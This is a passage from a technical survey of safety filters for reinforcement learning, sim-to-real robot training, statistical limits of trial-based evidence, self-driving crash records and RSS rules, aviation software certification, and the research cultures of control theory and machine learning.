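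Krasowski and colleagues drew the disturbances from the same bounded set that the proof assumes, so the absence of violations confirms that the software behaves as proved. The experiment doesn't test whether the bound would hold for a real quadrotor.

On the quadrotor, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it had to intervene less often. Projection moves the action only to the edge of the safe set, which can leave few safe actions at the next step. Small numerical errors also made some of its optimisation problems unsolvable, so it needed a backup anyway. The masking method for continuous actions requires the range of safe actions to have the same centre as the full range. For the car at 43 metres, this would mean cutting the range from −5 to 5 m/s² down to −2.45 to 2.45 m/s², which would forbid hard braking as well as hard acceleration.

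Both tasks consist of staying near a balanced position, far from the limits. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may change on more complex tasks.

### Training with the filter on

A policy trained without a filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. Control can then switch rapidly between the policy and the filter, which engineers call chattering. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) found, in simulations and flights with a small Crazyflie drone, that policies performed better if they trained with the filter and learned to account for it.

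The filter also removes information that the learner could use. Suppose the car's policy proposes acceleration of 3 m/s² on one run and 5 m/s² on another. The predictive filter changes both to 2.45 and both earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from the reward that 3 was closer to an acceptable proposal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They studied training with the filter treated either as part of the outside world or as the last layer of the learner's own network. The second method calculates how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. When the proposal is above 2.45, changing it slightly has no effect on the executed action, so that part of the learning signal disappears.

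Markgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a robot navigating around obstacles. Building the filter into the network worked worse on three of the four tasks when the algorithm's policy picked a single action for each state, and some training runs never converged. The two approaches gave the same results when the policy sampled actions from a learned distribution.

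The usual remedy is to penalise the learner in proportion to how far the filter had to move its action. Krasowski and colleagues found that even with a constant penalty, the filtered agent beat the average unfiltered one. Using remedies of this kind, Markgraf and colleagues got the built-in filter to perform as well as the external one or better. But they tried two remedies for the built-in filter and compared the better one with a single remedy for the external filter. The built-in filter also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. On the obstacle course, however, where the best route runs close to the obstacles, a penalty slightly worsened the performance of one of the algorithms.

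Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, object to abrupt switching itself. Their method, AutoSafe, blends the learned action with a safe one:

$$\tilde u = (1-\lambda)\,u + \lambda\,u_{\text{safe}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. The learner's action therefore usually still has some effect and provides a learning signal, and the random variation in its actions shrinks near the boundary. Training with this method succeeded both in simulation and on a physical cart-pole. But a blend of a safe and an unsafe action is not always safe. For the car, equal parts of full braking and full acceleration amount to coasting, which is safe for another 0.1 seconds at 43 metres from the wall but not at 41.5. Cao and colleagues choose $\lambda$ to keep the probability of an unsafe action low, using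 an approximation of the safety margin, and also allow a hard override.

### Optimal learning under a perfect filter

Many researchers have assumed that a filter must limit how good a policy can become. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that this isn't so if the filter $\phi$ is perfect:

$$\phi(x,u) \in U_{\text{safe}}(x) \;\text{ for every } u, \qquad \phi(x,u) = u \;\text{ for every } u \in U_{\text{safe}}(x).$$

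$U_{\text{safe}}(x)$ now contains every action that keeps the system in the largest safe set. The argument is short. A perfect filter makes every policy safe, so the learner can do no better than the best safe policy. It also never changes a safe policy, so the learner can still find the best one. If a policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible return with the filter on, then

$$V_{\text{filtered}}(x) \ge V^*_{\text{safe}}(x) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the largest safe set},$$

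where $V^*_{\text{safe}}$ is the best return of any policy that never fails. An RL algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one, although the theorem doesn't say how fast.

Almost all the difficulty is in obtaining a perfect filter. With an imperfect one, the learner can reach only the best policy that the filter allows. For example, if the filter keeps a car 80 metres from a wall at 20 m/s when 40 metres would be enough, the car will never learn to go closer at that speed.

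Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two driving tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The car has more than 40 observation variables, far too many for exact reachability, so they trained a neural network to estimate which states are safe. A filter that relied on this estimate alone reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. A second filter simulated each proposed action, followed by the backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car came to a stop safely. It had no violations in five training runs per task. On both tasks the filtered policies earned at least as much reward as an unfiltered one, and on one task the second filter led to clearly higher reward.

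CPO had the most violations on one task and the second most on the other, but it is designed only to keep violations within a budget. The filter that had none benefited from being tested on a simulated car. The benchmark provides no equations of motion, so the filter tested actions in a simulator too. On a road, the car's actual stop would differ from the simulated one.

### Adaptive control under a learned policy

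Adaptive control can preserve the conditions in which a policy learned, rather than limiting the policy as a filter does. Vernade and colleagues show this in an experiment with the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained a policy with SAC for a million steps, then ran it for another million without further learning. 200,000 steps into the second run, they halved the damping in all six joints, as fresh lubrication might, and the policy's performance dropped sharply.

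The policy's torques no longer suited the joints, but its gait was still sound. Vernade and colleagues therefore trained a version that outputs desired joint angles $r$ and leaves the torques to a simple controller:

$$u = k_r\,r + k_p\,\theta + k_d\,\dot\theta.$$

If each joint behaves roughly like a damped spring with natural frequency $\omega$ and damping ratio $\zeta$, it moves according to

$$\ddot\theta + (2\zeta\omega - k_d)\,\dot\theta + (\omega^2 - k_p)\,\theta = k_r\,r.$$

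Halving the damping reduces $2\zeta\omega$ to $\zeta\omega$, and setting $k_d = -\zeta\omega$ restores the original motion. To find this value while the robot runs, the controller uses model-reference adaptive control, a family of methods that includes the MIT rule. Vernade and colleagues recorded 200,000 steps of normal running, fitted a linear model to them, and had the controller adjust $k_d$ to make the joints behave like that model again.

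With $k_d$ fixed at zero, this arrangement did only slightly better than the original policy after the change, but with adaptation the robot ran well again.

The stability proof does not apply to the combined method. Contact with the ground made the usual tracking error too large to be useful, so Vernade and colleagues replaced it with the error of a one-step prediction. They state that this change gives up the guarantees of the linear theory. They also had to make the adaptation very slow to prevent instability, and they don't claim that adaptation works better than further training of the policy. The experiment measured how well the robot ran and set no safety limits, so it is evidence only of robust performance.

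### Perception, models and the definition of harm

A filter tests actions from the state its sensors report. Suppose the car's distance sensor reads two metres too long, so it reports 43 metres when the wall is 41 metres away. The predictive filter again permits acceleration of 2.45 m/s² for a tenth of a second. Even if the car brakes fully from then on, it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a perception system verified to be accurate within known bounds, but this verification is very difficult for a neural network that interprets camera images. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception by having a learned perception system and a safety-oriented one work together.

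The filter also needs a model that covers everything the real machine might do. Checking the model against recordings confirms only that it covers the recorded behaviour. *Physical AI* adds the practical conditions that the state estimate is recent, a corrective action exists, and the filter has a fallback for when its own calculation fails. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the guarantee no longer holds if the decision module or safety controller is faulty.

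Finally, somebody has to decide which states count as harmful. Krasowski and colleagues found that most published work requires only that the system stay near a target or avoid a forbidden region. Traffic rules are more complicated, because a car must wait at a red light and also clear the junction promptly at a green one. Designers often settle for "legal safety", which does not count collisions that other road users make unavoidable. Forbidden states are even harder to define in conversation. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes a filter that would, for example, make an AI system specify a microwave-safe bowl.

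## Robot demonstrations, road miles and flight certification

Running a physical robot tests both the assumptions behind a safety proof and the accuracy of a simulator, because the robot's actual friction, delays and sensor errors may differ from what its designers assumed. But tests on physical machines are slow, and the failures that matter most may happen only once in millions of hours.

### From the simulator to the robot

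Most learned walking robots learn to walk in a simulator, because no physical robot could fall over as often as a beginner needs to. The simulator gets the masses, the friction and the motor delays slightly wrong. Since about 2017 researchers have usually dealt with this by training on many slightly wrong simulators at once, a method called domain randomisation. Before each run the program draws a set of physical parameters $\mu$ from a distribution $P$, and the policy maximises its average reward over all of them:

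$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim P}\left[\, J_r(\pi;\mu) \,\right].$$

If the policy works across the whole range, it has a good chance of working on the real robot, provided the robot resembles something in the range.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a policy for a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation, automatically widening the range of simulated conditions whenever the policy had mastered the current ones. A conventional algorithm chose which faces of the cube to turn, and the network moved the fingers. The physical hand solved the hardest scrambles in two of ten trials. Walking transferred better from simulation to hardware. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on simulated terrain with simulated sensor faults, so that it learned to rely less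 on its view of the ground when that view was unreliable. The robot then completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time that signposts recommend for people.

Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, argues that none of this is new, because all of optimal control depends on simulation. An LQR controller can be computed by simulating the system, calculating how much each action affected the cost, and adjusting the actions accordingly. Arthur Bryson invented this way of computing gradients for general control problems in 1962, and machine learning researchers now call it backpropagation. On Recht's account, RL for robots is still optimal control, except that researchers no longer write down the equations of motion. Training for an average over many possible parameters also has a precedent in dual control, which has attracted bursts of interest since the 1960s.

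An average can hide a rare disaster, as it did in the benchmarks. Suppose the car driving towards a wall can normally brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. In one simulated run in a thousand, the road is icy, which the car cannot detect, and it needs 100 metres. Suppose also that the penalty for a crash equals that for 10,000 metres of unnecessary distance. Crashing on ice then adds an average penalty of 10 metres per run, whereas leaving an extra 50 metres adds 50 on nearly every run. The policy with the best average therefore drives into the wall whenever there is ice. A robust controller would always leave 100 metres for braking, and Recht remarks that people hate robust control for this conservatism.

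It is also unclear where the distribution $P$ should come from. Engineers keep an expensive robot's built-in controllers switched on, for its safety and their own, and this limits what they can measure. Suppose that a joint obeys $x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + b\,u(k)$, that its built-in controller applies $u = -0.5x$, and that recordings show the error $x$ halving at every step. A simulator with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ fits these recordings perfectly, and so does one with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 2$. If the controller is changed to $u = -1.5x$, the error in the first simulator still halves at every step, with alternating sign, but in the second it grows by half at every step, which means the new controller is unstable.

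More physical detail doesn't necessarily help. Recht mentions a paper on autonomous driving, presented in his class, in which a crude model with a low sampling rate did as well as a more accurate one. He writes that "your model needs to be perfect in exactly the right places", but a designer usually can't know in advance which places those are. In a related post, he asks how anyone could validate a claim that a simulator has high fidelity.

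Robust control theorists have warned about simulators throughout their field's history. One warning is that a controller may exploit quirks that exist only in the simulator, as the hopping and swirling humanoids probably did. Another concerns errors that are harmless separately and dangerous together. Take two joints whose errors each halve at every step, and suppose that a fraction $p$ of the second joint's error leaks into the first, and a fraction $q$ of the first joint's error into the second:

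$$\begin{pmatrix} e_1 \\ e_2 \end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & p \\ q & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} e_1 \\ e_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $q$ is zero, the system is stable for every value of $p$, and if $p$ is zero, it is stable for every value of $q$. If both are 0.6, the errors grow by 10% per step. An engineer who varies one parameter at a time, leaving the other at zero, will never find the fault. Control theorists developed the structured singular value, a measure of how much combined error a system can tolerate, for problems of this type. Randomised training can also expose the fault, because it varies both parameters at once, but only if the simulator includes both leaks. With $p$ and $q$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.6, about one simulated run in twenty would be unstable.

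Recht writes that in practice roboticists deploy the robot, see what goes wrong, add the missing effect to the simulator and train again. He concedes that this has worked very well so far, although it drives the old control theorists mad. In another post he says that real robustness comes from engineering expertise, years of simulation and pilot programmes rather than from mathematical rigour. A pilot programme produces a record of trials, and statistical methods can measure how much evidence that record provides.

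### The rule of three

If every trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ trials all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it lies behind the limits given for several of the earlier experiments.

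| Record without a failure | Failure rate it supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 trials | below about 14% |
| 100 trials | below about 3% |
| 1 million trials | below about 3 in a million |
| 3 billion hours | below about 1 per billion hours |

A thousand machines running nonstop would need about 340 years to complete the testing in the last row. The rule allows only for a true failure rate higher than the estimate. *Physical AI* uses a stricter convention that also allows for a lower one, and concludes that 20 successes in 20 trials support a success rate of at least 83.2%.

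Kim points out that robot demonstrations typically consist of 10 to 100 trials, and that even a system with a million successes can fail on the next run if nobody has proved invariance. That is correct, but a million successes would still be evidence that a robot performing the manoeuvre a thousand times a day would fail at most about once a year. Whether that is safe enough depends on what happens when the manoeuvre fails.

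The more serious weakness is that the rule assumes the trials are independent. *Physical AI* notes that trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Suppose that a hundred trials consist of ten arrangements of objects, each repeated ten times, and that the robot always does the same thing in the same arrangement. The laboratory then has in effect only ten trials, and a perfect record supports only a failure rate below 26%. For the same reason, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, says that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried, not on how many times the robot picked them up. The rule also applies only to the conditions tested, so even a large number of trials on dry roads would not show how the car behaves on ice.

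### What 96% means on a production line

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new AI model for controlling robots, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable of its kind. The model turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements. In a proof of concept with Mercedes-Benz, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them, while a second AI model kept track of the workflow. Google DeepMind reported a success rate of 96%, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

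The robot worked on production lines in Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany, so this is stronger evidence than a laboratory video. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how fast the line moved. The number of trials matters because it affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99.9%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be about 94.6% to 97.1%.

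Even the best of these figures would be low for a factory. At a 96% success rate, a robot that handles 500 brackets in a shift would fail about 20 times, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) quotes a reader who remarked that the remaining 4% is what counts on an assembly line. Progress is evidently fast, however. The same article reports that in the company's own tests of single tasks, the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. For DeepMind's previous robot model, humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in.

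None of these percentages measures safety, because a robot that harmlessly drops a bracket counts as failing, while one that brushes against a worker's arm and then delivers the bracket counts as succeeding. The announcement did include a safety figure, 99.5% resistance to instructions that disguise a dangerous request as a routine one, but it was for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon.

### More careful trials

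Robotics researchers have criticised their own habits in much the same terms. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) object that most papers report little besides the success rate. They ask researchers to state the exact test conditions, use several measures, analyse the results statistically and describe how the robot fails.

Measuring a robot's success rate reliably takes more trials than most laboratories are used to. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, calculates that when a robot succeeds half the time, ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way, and a hundred trials reduce it to about 10. Comparing two policies takes even more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 trials of each policy.

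Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) carried out one of the most careful studies so far, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The team tested whether a robot learns a new task better if it has first learned hundreds of others. They trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then refined them for single tasks such as slicing an apple or fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. They compared these with policies trained only on the single task, in 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation.

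The procedure resembled a clinical trial. The operator did not know which policy was controlling the robot. For each starting arrangement, the operator ran every policy once, in random order, and used a transparent overlay on the camera image to put the objects back between runs. Each policy had 50 real trials per task and condition. Operators answered yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people re-checked about 27% of the trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of those.

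The broadly trained policies did better overall, and their advantage grew when conditions changed. In simulation, they were significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 when lighting, textures and camera positions were altered. The large samples also exposed faults that a short demonstration could have missed. When a refined policy was tested on turning a cup upside down in simulation, the robot stayed motionless in 89 of 200 trials. After the evaluation, the team found that a programming error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team checked the effect in a smaller simulated experiment. Correcting the error made little difference under normal conditions but improved the broadly trained policy when conditions changed.

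The Toyota team warns against reading much into the absolute success rates. It made the tasks hard enough that the robots would succeed about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that level. The study therefore shows convincingly which training method is better, but it doesn't estimate how often a robot in a kitchen would do harm. The team tested the learned policies' skill and left collision avoidance to a conventional controller running underneath them.

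Other researchers are trying to make careful evaluation possible with fewer real trials. In a sequential test, researchers check the results after every trial and stop as soon as they are clear, correcting for the repeated checks. *Physical AI* reports that one such test needs up to 32% fewer trials than competing tests for the same reliability. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to graded scores, which carry more information than success or failure. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines whether many simulated trials can supplement a few real ones without invalidating the conclusion.

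Simulated trials can replace some real ones if the experimenter measures how wrong the simulator is. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated trials. The experimenter then recreates 50 of them on the real robot, which succeeds 40 times, compared with 45 for the simulated robot in the same 50 trials. The simulator is too optimistic by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80%. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the 50 pairs, and it is small only if the real and simulated robots tend to succeed and fail in the same cases. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that this method reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when agreement is high, and not at all when there is hardly any agreement. The method helps with success rates around 80%. If a failure happens once in a million hours, 50 real trials would almost certainly include no example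 of it, so the experimenter could not use them to work out the correction.

### Formal rules for driving

Cars have accumulated far more experience than robots, and here the two kinds of evidence have competed directly. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car was no worse, a company would have to drive

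$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

A year later Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, argued in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that trying to demonstrate safety statistically from miles driven was hopeless. Human driving causes about one death per million hours. They thought society would demand one death per billion hours from self-driving cars, which would take on the order of 30 billion miles to demonstrate. Any change to the software that plans the car's movements also changes how other drivers respond, so the company would have to restart the mileage count.

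They proposed rules instead, under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The simplest concerns following another car. Let the rear car travel at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. Suppose that the front car suddenly brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, during which it may even accelerate at up to $a_{\max}$, and then it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. A collision is impossible if the gap is at least

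$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\max}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

This formula adds a response time to the stopping distance of the car in front of the wall and subtracts the front car's stopping distance. With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 1 second, $a_{\max} = 2$, $b_{\min} = 5$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s², the gap must be at least 44.4 metres. Similar formulas cover cars beside each other and cars that approach head-on. When the gap becomes too small, the rules prescribe a response, and the paper proves by induction that a car which always follows them never causes an accident.

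In control theory terms, this is an invariant set with a backup controller, with the usual strengths and weaknesses. The proof holds for any number of driving hours, and it stays valid when the planning software changes, as long as the new software obeys the rules. But the guarantee holds only if other drivers behave as assumed. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the required gap grows from 44.4 to 49.4 metres, and a car that keeps the shorter gap may hit it. Assuming the worst about everybody would make the car undrivable, so the designers ask only for "reasonable" assumptions, which somebody has to define. IEEE 2846 (2022), an engineering standard based partly on RSS, lists which assumptions a safety model must make about other road users but does not set their values.

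RSS also doesn't guarantee that a car will never crash, since a car that obeys it can still be in an accident that somebody else causes. The proof covers planning but not perception, so a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can keep the correct distance from everything else and still hit the pedestrian.

For perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues returned to statistics and proposed using redundant sensing systems to reduce the test driving needed. Suppose that one system uses only cameras and another only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and that each misses something dangerous once in 30,000 hours. If their errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, confirming the rate for each system takes only 90,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred cars can drive in three months at ten hours a day. The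 billion-hour figure depends on the errors being independent. If heavy rain or an unusual object causes one in a hundred of each system's failures to coincide with a failure of the other, the joint failure rate is about one in 3 million hours, more than 300 times the target.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gathered its safety evidence by driving. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared its crashes up to January 2025 with those of human drivers. They counted only miles without a person behind the wheel and matched the human figures to the same areas and types of road.

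The cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers in all three categories the study examined: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag opened and crashes with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96% rarer (95% interval: 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common.

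RAND's calculation did not rule this out, because injuries are much more common than deaths, and a large difference takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. The calculation still applies to deaths. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about 0.6 deaths would be expected in 56.7 million miles. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would have supported only an upper limit of about 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate.

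The study has other limits. Its authors work for the company, although the crash reports come from a federal database. Police never hear about many minor crashes by human drivers, so any comparison of minor injuries needs to adjust for the missing ones. Waymo also changed its software repeatedly during the study period, so the results average over many versions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would say that the count of miles should have restarted with each change. If every version was at least as safe as the one before, the average understates the safety of the newest. That is plausible for a company that tests each release, but the crash figures alone can't show it.

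The result nevertheless measures how often people got hurt, and it includes the effects of perception errors, hardware faults, rain and other people's bad driving in the proportions in which they occurred. No theorem about following distances can provide that evidence. But it is available only after the cars have driven, and a regulator deciding whether to approve an aircraft can't wait for crash data.

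### Failure rates that nobody can test

Recht contrasted the best accuracy at the time on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, which was 88.5%, with the failure rates of about one in a billion that safe autonomy requires. The second number comes from aviation. When regulators set their targets for large passenger aircraft, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them were due to the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one accident in 10 million hours for all systems together. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible system failures that could destroy it, so each of them may occur at most once in a billion hours:

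$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}.$$

No manufacturer flies three billion hours to demonstrate this. Engineers measure how often individual parts fail, which happens often enough to count, and use those rates and the design to calculate how often the whole system would fail. Two hydraulic systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, if nothing can disable them together. Like Mobileye's calculation, this one depends on the failures being independent, so certification engineers spend much of their effort looking for single events that could disable both systems, such as damage to pipes that run side by side past an engine. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

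Software doesn't fit this scheme, because it doesn't wear out. A programming error is there from the beginning and causes a failure whenever certain inputs arrive. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish a rate of one failure per billion hours. Regulators therefore ask for design assurance, which is evidence about how carefully the developers worked, instead of a failure rate.

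The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sorts programs by the harm an error could do and sets 71 objectives for the most critical level. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the program permits reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and turning, the developers need at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

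Regulators accept evidence that flight software followed prescribed procedures, although this evidence neither proves that failures cannot happen nor measures how often they do. They accept it because aircraft with such software have had very few accidents due to software errors, so the argument rests partly on an operating record. That record covers conventional programs and is hard to extend to learned ones.

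A neural network satisfies the letter of these rules too easily. It performs the same multiplications on every camera image, so testing it on a single image can run nearly all of the code. Its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, none of which an engineer can trace to a requirement such as "recognise the runway". A network that keeps learning in flight adds another difficulty, which NASA met on its F-15. Emami and colleagues recount that engineers could not predict how the controller would behave in unexpected conditions.

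Verification can fill part of the gap when a network has a precise specification. ACAS Xu, which tells drones which way to turn to avoid other aircraft, relied on a table of recommended turns that was too large for many onboard computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that individual networks had properties such as never advising a turn when the correct advice is to fly on. Nobody can write a comparable specification for recognising a runway in a photograph.

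The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in writing rules for learned components. Its 2024 concept paper adds "learning assurance" to the usual process. Developers must define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, keep the test data separate from the training data, and estimate how well the trained network will do on new inputs. The paper covers systems that assist a crew or work in a team with it, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal on AI, which is based on these ideas. Two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, began work in 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying such components.

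The new guidance brings machine learning methods into certification, since an estimate of performance on new inputs is a statistical claim based on a test set. Such an estimate can't establish a rate of one failure per billion hours, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave. An older industry standard, ASTM F3269, avoids the problem by applying the Simplex idea to aircraft, with a monitor developed to the full level of assurance so that the learned component needs no separate proof. But the monitor has to detect a bad command without relying on the network that produced it. This is straightforward for bank angle, which gyroscopes measure directly, but much harder when the network has misidentified a taxiway as the runway.

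## Conferences, publication counts and public debates

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a machine learning theorist who co-wrote a standard textbook on machine learning, wanted a formal proof that self-driving cars keep a safe distance. Cases like his make it less obvious that control theorists and machine learning researchers ever formed two camps. The fields' journals and conferences, and their members' public statements, provide some evidence on whether they did.

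### What each field has asked of a paper

In 1978, *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, a leading control journal, published Doyle's two-page counterexample, which contained no experiment. In 2018, NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted Mania, Guy and Recht's study of random search, which used simulations rather than theorems to support its claims.

Vernade and colleagues treat this difference as one between research cultures. They add that control theorists have usually derived their guarantees with pen and paper, and have widely accepted certificates computed by a program only fairly recently. Much of the adaptive control literature of the past three decades, thousands of papers, is devoted to constructing Lyapunov functions. RL researchers instead adopted what Richard Sutton in 2019 called the "bitter lesson", that general methods using a lot of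 computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of the problem. Anyone who believes this has little reason to spend years on a Lyapunov function for one type of machine. But the lesson is about performance, and Sutton drew it from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where a program's mistakes during training hurt nobody.

Vernade and colleagues write as insiders and do not count papers, and exceptions to their account are easy to find. In 2017, Constrained Policy Optimization, with its theorem about cost limits, appeared at ICML, another main machine learning conference, and Berkenkamp and colleagues presented their stability guarantee at NIPS. Aswani and colleagues published their experiments with buildings and quadrotors in *Automatica*, a control journal. Since 2021 NeurIPS has asked authors to fill in a checklist that covers complete proofs for theorems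 as well as error bars for experiments. The main difference between the cultures is therefore that good benchmark scores can get an RL paper published without a theorem, while a control paper without a guarantee is harder to publish.

Machine learning researchers also argue about rigour among themselves. In 2017 Ali Rahimi, accepting an award at NIPS for a paper he had written with Recht, compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers relied on techniques without knowing why they worked. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objected. In his abstract in the agenda for *Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?*, a workshop at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, LeCun concedes that the field would benefit greatly from better theory. But he describes deep learning as partly an engineering science, which also advances through intuition and "empirical exploration".

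People who demand proofs do not always agree on what a proof is. In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes VIPER, a microprocessor that British defence researchers designed in the 1980s for safety-critical uses. Its promoters said that they had mathematically proved the design correct. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to the technology, sued the Ministry of Defence over this claim. Experts disagreed about whether the mixture of formal and informal arguments amounted to a proof, and the company went out of business before a court could decide. Kim similarly complains that the mathematics of barrier functions may be sound, but the word "safe" leads readers to expect more than it proves.

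The demand for proofs is also old in computer science. Tony Hoare, who helped found the study of program correctness, asked in 1996 how software had become so reliable when hardly anyone proved it correct. He credited design reviews, well-targeted testing, fixing errors in products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering. Regulators rely on much the same practices when they certify flight software.

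### Conferences for both fields

Since 2016 the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control (CDC), the main annual conference of control theorists, has held special sessions on learning-based control, organised by Angela Schoellig, Matthias Müller, Sebastian Trimpe and Melanie Zeilinger. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, on which the four organisers are lead authors, counts 30 sessions and 182 papers from more than 100 institutions.

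The Conference on Robot Learning first met in November 2017 in Mountain View, California. Its organisers, from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, announced it as a meeting on the intersection of robotics and machine learning. Learning for Dynamics and Control first met at MIT in May 2019. Its founders, who included Recht and Zeilinger, set more demanding goals. They wrote that control theory, which was rooted in model-based design, would have to rethink its foundations now that so much data was available, and that machine learning had to go beyond recognising patterns and take on the control of dynamical systems. They hoped to create a community that would think rigorously across the disciplines.

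In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS invited the control theorist Shamma to give a talk. *Feedback Control Perspectives on Learning* (Shamma, 2020) applied ideas such as robustness and stabilisation to systems in which several learners react to one another. Shamma also remarked that feedback control had been achieving superhuman performance for decades.

These meetings involved people who already worked in both fields. Schoellig, for example, co-wrote the stability paper that Berkenkamp presented at NIPS a year after the CDC sessions began.

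### What the publication counts measure

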